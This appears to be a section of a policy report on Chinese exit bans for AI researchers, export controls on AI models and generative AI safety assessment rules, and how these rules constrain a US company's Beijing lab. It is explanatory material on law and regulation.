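Bloomberg reported in May that selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need government approval to travel abroad (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. By September the government had told some of those affected that their spouses and children also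 needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text of the regulation, State Council Order 841, with an English translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have violated rules, such as those on export control or technology exports, in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The article sets terms of six months to three years for two other kinds of exit ban but no term for this one. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can skip this if telling the person might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

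Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the order does not create a new travel approval system. They say officials may not stop someone merely because of their job or employer. Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), finds that the order gives a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds and mentions the reported exit ban on the head of Manus.

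The exit-ban regulation covers Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, because Article 4 makes no exception for them. The Japanese news agency Kyodo also reported that the regulation covers Chinese nationals at foreign private companies, according to RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*. Article 4 does not cover an American researcher in Beijing, though other Chinese law allows officials to stop a foreigner who is a criminal suspect from leaving. It is less clear whether the approval requirement applies to staff of foreign companies. Bloomberg named only Chinese companies, but officials select individuals, so they could presumably include someone who works for Microsoft.

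The cyberspace regulator said that the new regulation targets illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers (Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026)). Critics worry mainly about how much discretion officials have. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that only actual cases will show outsiders how officials use the power (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

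### Limits on foreign access, and Beijing's reasons

The catalogue proposal came after private talks about stricter limits. Reuters reported that in June and early July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Chinese legal experts meeting in May had proposed three levels of control for open-source AI: a simple filing for basic tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public or foreign release for the most sensitive. The October proposal is milder on open models because it would give them automatic licences.

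The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to keep AI under human control and prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Reuters' sources said officials were also deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China. The US government gave very similar reasons for restricting Mythos in June. CAISI's tests of Chinese models suggest that both governments have some reason to fear this kind of model in the other's hands.

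Economic interest is also part of the case for controls in both countries. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the view that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own, so it needs to protect more. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance", since it targets industries in which China has a growing advantage.

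The two governments differ more in method than in purpose. China asked for comments on its catalogue and published numerical thresholds, while Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect without notice and named two models from one company. But the United States restricts what foreign staff may see and, unlike China, does not require its own AI researchers to get permission for holidays abroad. Neither government published its evidence in its most important case, which was Manus for China and Fable 5 for the United States.

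### The generative AI measures

China's main safety rules for language models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public.

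WizardLM-2 was probably outside the measures, because mainland users could not normally reach Hugging Face. If a Chinese company had downloaded the weights and built a public chatbot, that company would have been the provider, with a provider's duties. It is less clear whether the measures would have applied to the team if it had also uploaded the weights to a Chinese download site, because the measures regulate services that generate content, and weights don't generate anything until someone runs them.

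Services that can influence public opinion, which in practice include most public chatbots, need a security assessment and a filing. The provider tests the model or hires someone to test it, then submits the results to the provincial cyberspace office. The national regulator also reviews the application before the service opens. Companies that only connect an app to a model already on file can usually register through a simpler process.

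A technical document that regulators issued in February 2024, TC260-003, describes the tests. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version sets these minimums:

| What the provider tests | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on 31 safety risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
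| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Ordinary questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test penalises a model that refuses everything. Some of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and violence, would also appear in a US company's release review. Others are political, including content that undermines national unity or the socialist system.

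The same behaviour can therefore help a model pass one country's review and make it fail the other's. For example, Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 to answer questions on censored subjects, and many of those answers would probably fail a Chinese assessment. To offer the model in both markets, a company would need two versions or a filter for the Chinese market.

The 2024 document also required any public service built on another company's model to use a model filed with the regulators. WizardLM-2 8x22B was built on a French model, so Microsoft might have failed this requirement even if the finished model behaved well.

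### When headquarters asks for records and a researcher

Suppose a US company's Beijing laboratory has trained a model from scratch, and reviewers in Redmond find that it sometimes gives dangerous chemical advice. To find out what in its training caused this, they ask for all the training records and for the lead engineer, a Chinese citizen, to spend three months in Redmond.

The laboratory would have to sort the records before sending anything:

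- **Test scores** can normally go, unless they come with details of a controlled training method.
- **Intermediate versions and training code** may need registration now, and a licence later, if the model is above one of the proposed thresholds.
- **Users' conversations** contain personal information. Under rules from March 2024, a company can generally export ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without a special procedure. Above that it needs a standard contract or certification, and above one million people a government security assessment.
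- **Important data**, perhaps from a Chinese industrial partner, needs a security assessment whatever the quantity.
- **State secrets** may not leave without official permission, and the laboratory may not even be allowed to describe them to headquarters.

If the engineer is not on the unpublished list, she needs no approval for her trip. But if she has already sent controlled code to Redmond without a required registration, officials could treat that as a violation and stop her from leaving, even if her manager in the United States ordered the transfer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China Links Export Controls To Exit Bans* warns that notice may not come beforehand, so she might not find out until she reached the airport.

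Keeping the employee in Beijing and meeting by video would not remove the risk. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether conversations, remote access and cloud storage could themselves transfer controlled technology. They recommend deciding in writing, before a trip, what an employee may discuss. A reviewer from Redmond could inspect the records in Beijing but would face the same limits on what to take home.

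Headquarters cannot lawfully solve this by insisting, even if the engineer agrees. The company can reduce the problem by excluding restricted data before training starts. Otherwise, its reviewers may have only the model's weights, like a US company that downloads a model from DeepSeek. They could still retrain the model to refuse chemical questions without learning where the dangerous answers came from. They could also decline to publish the model, which requires no permission from Beijing.
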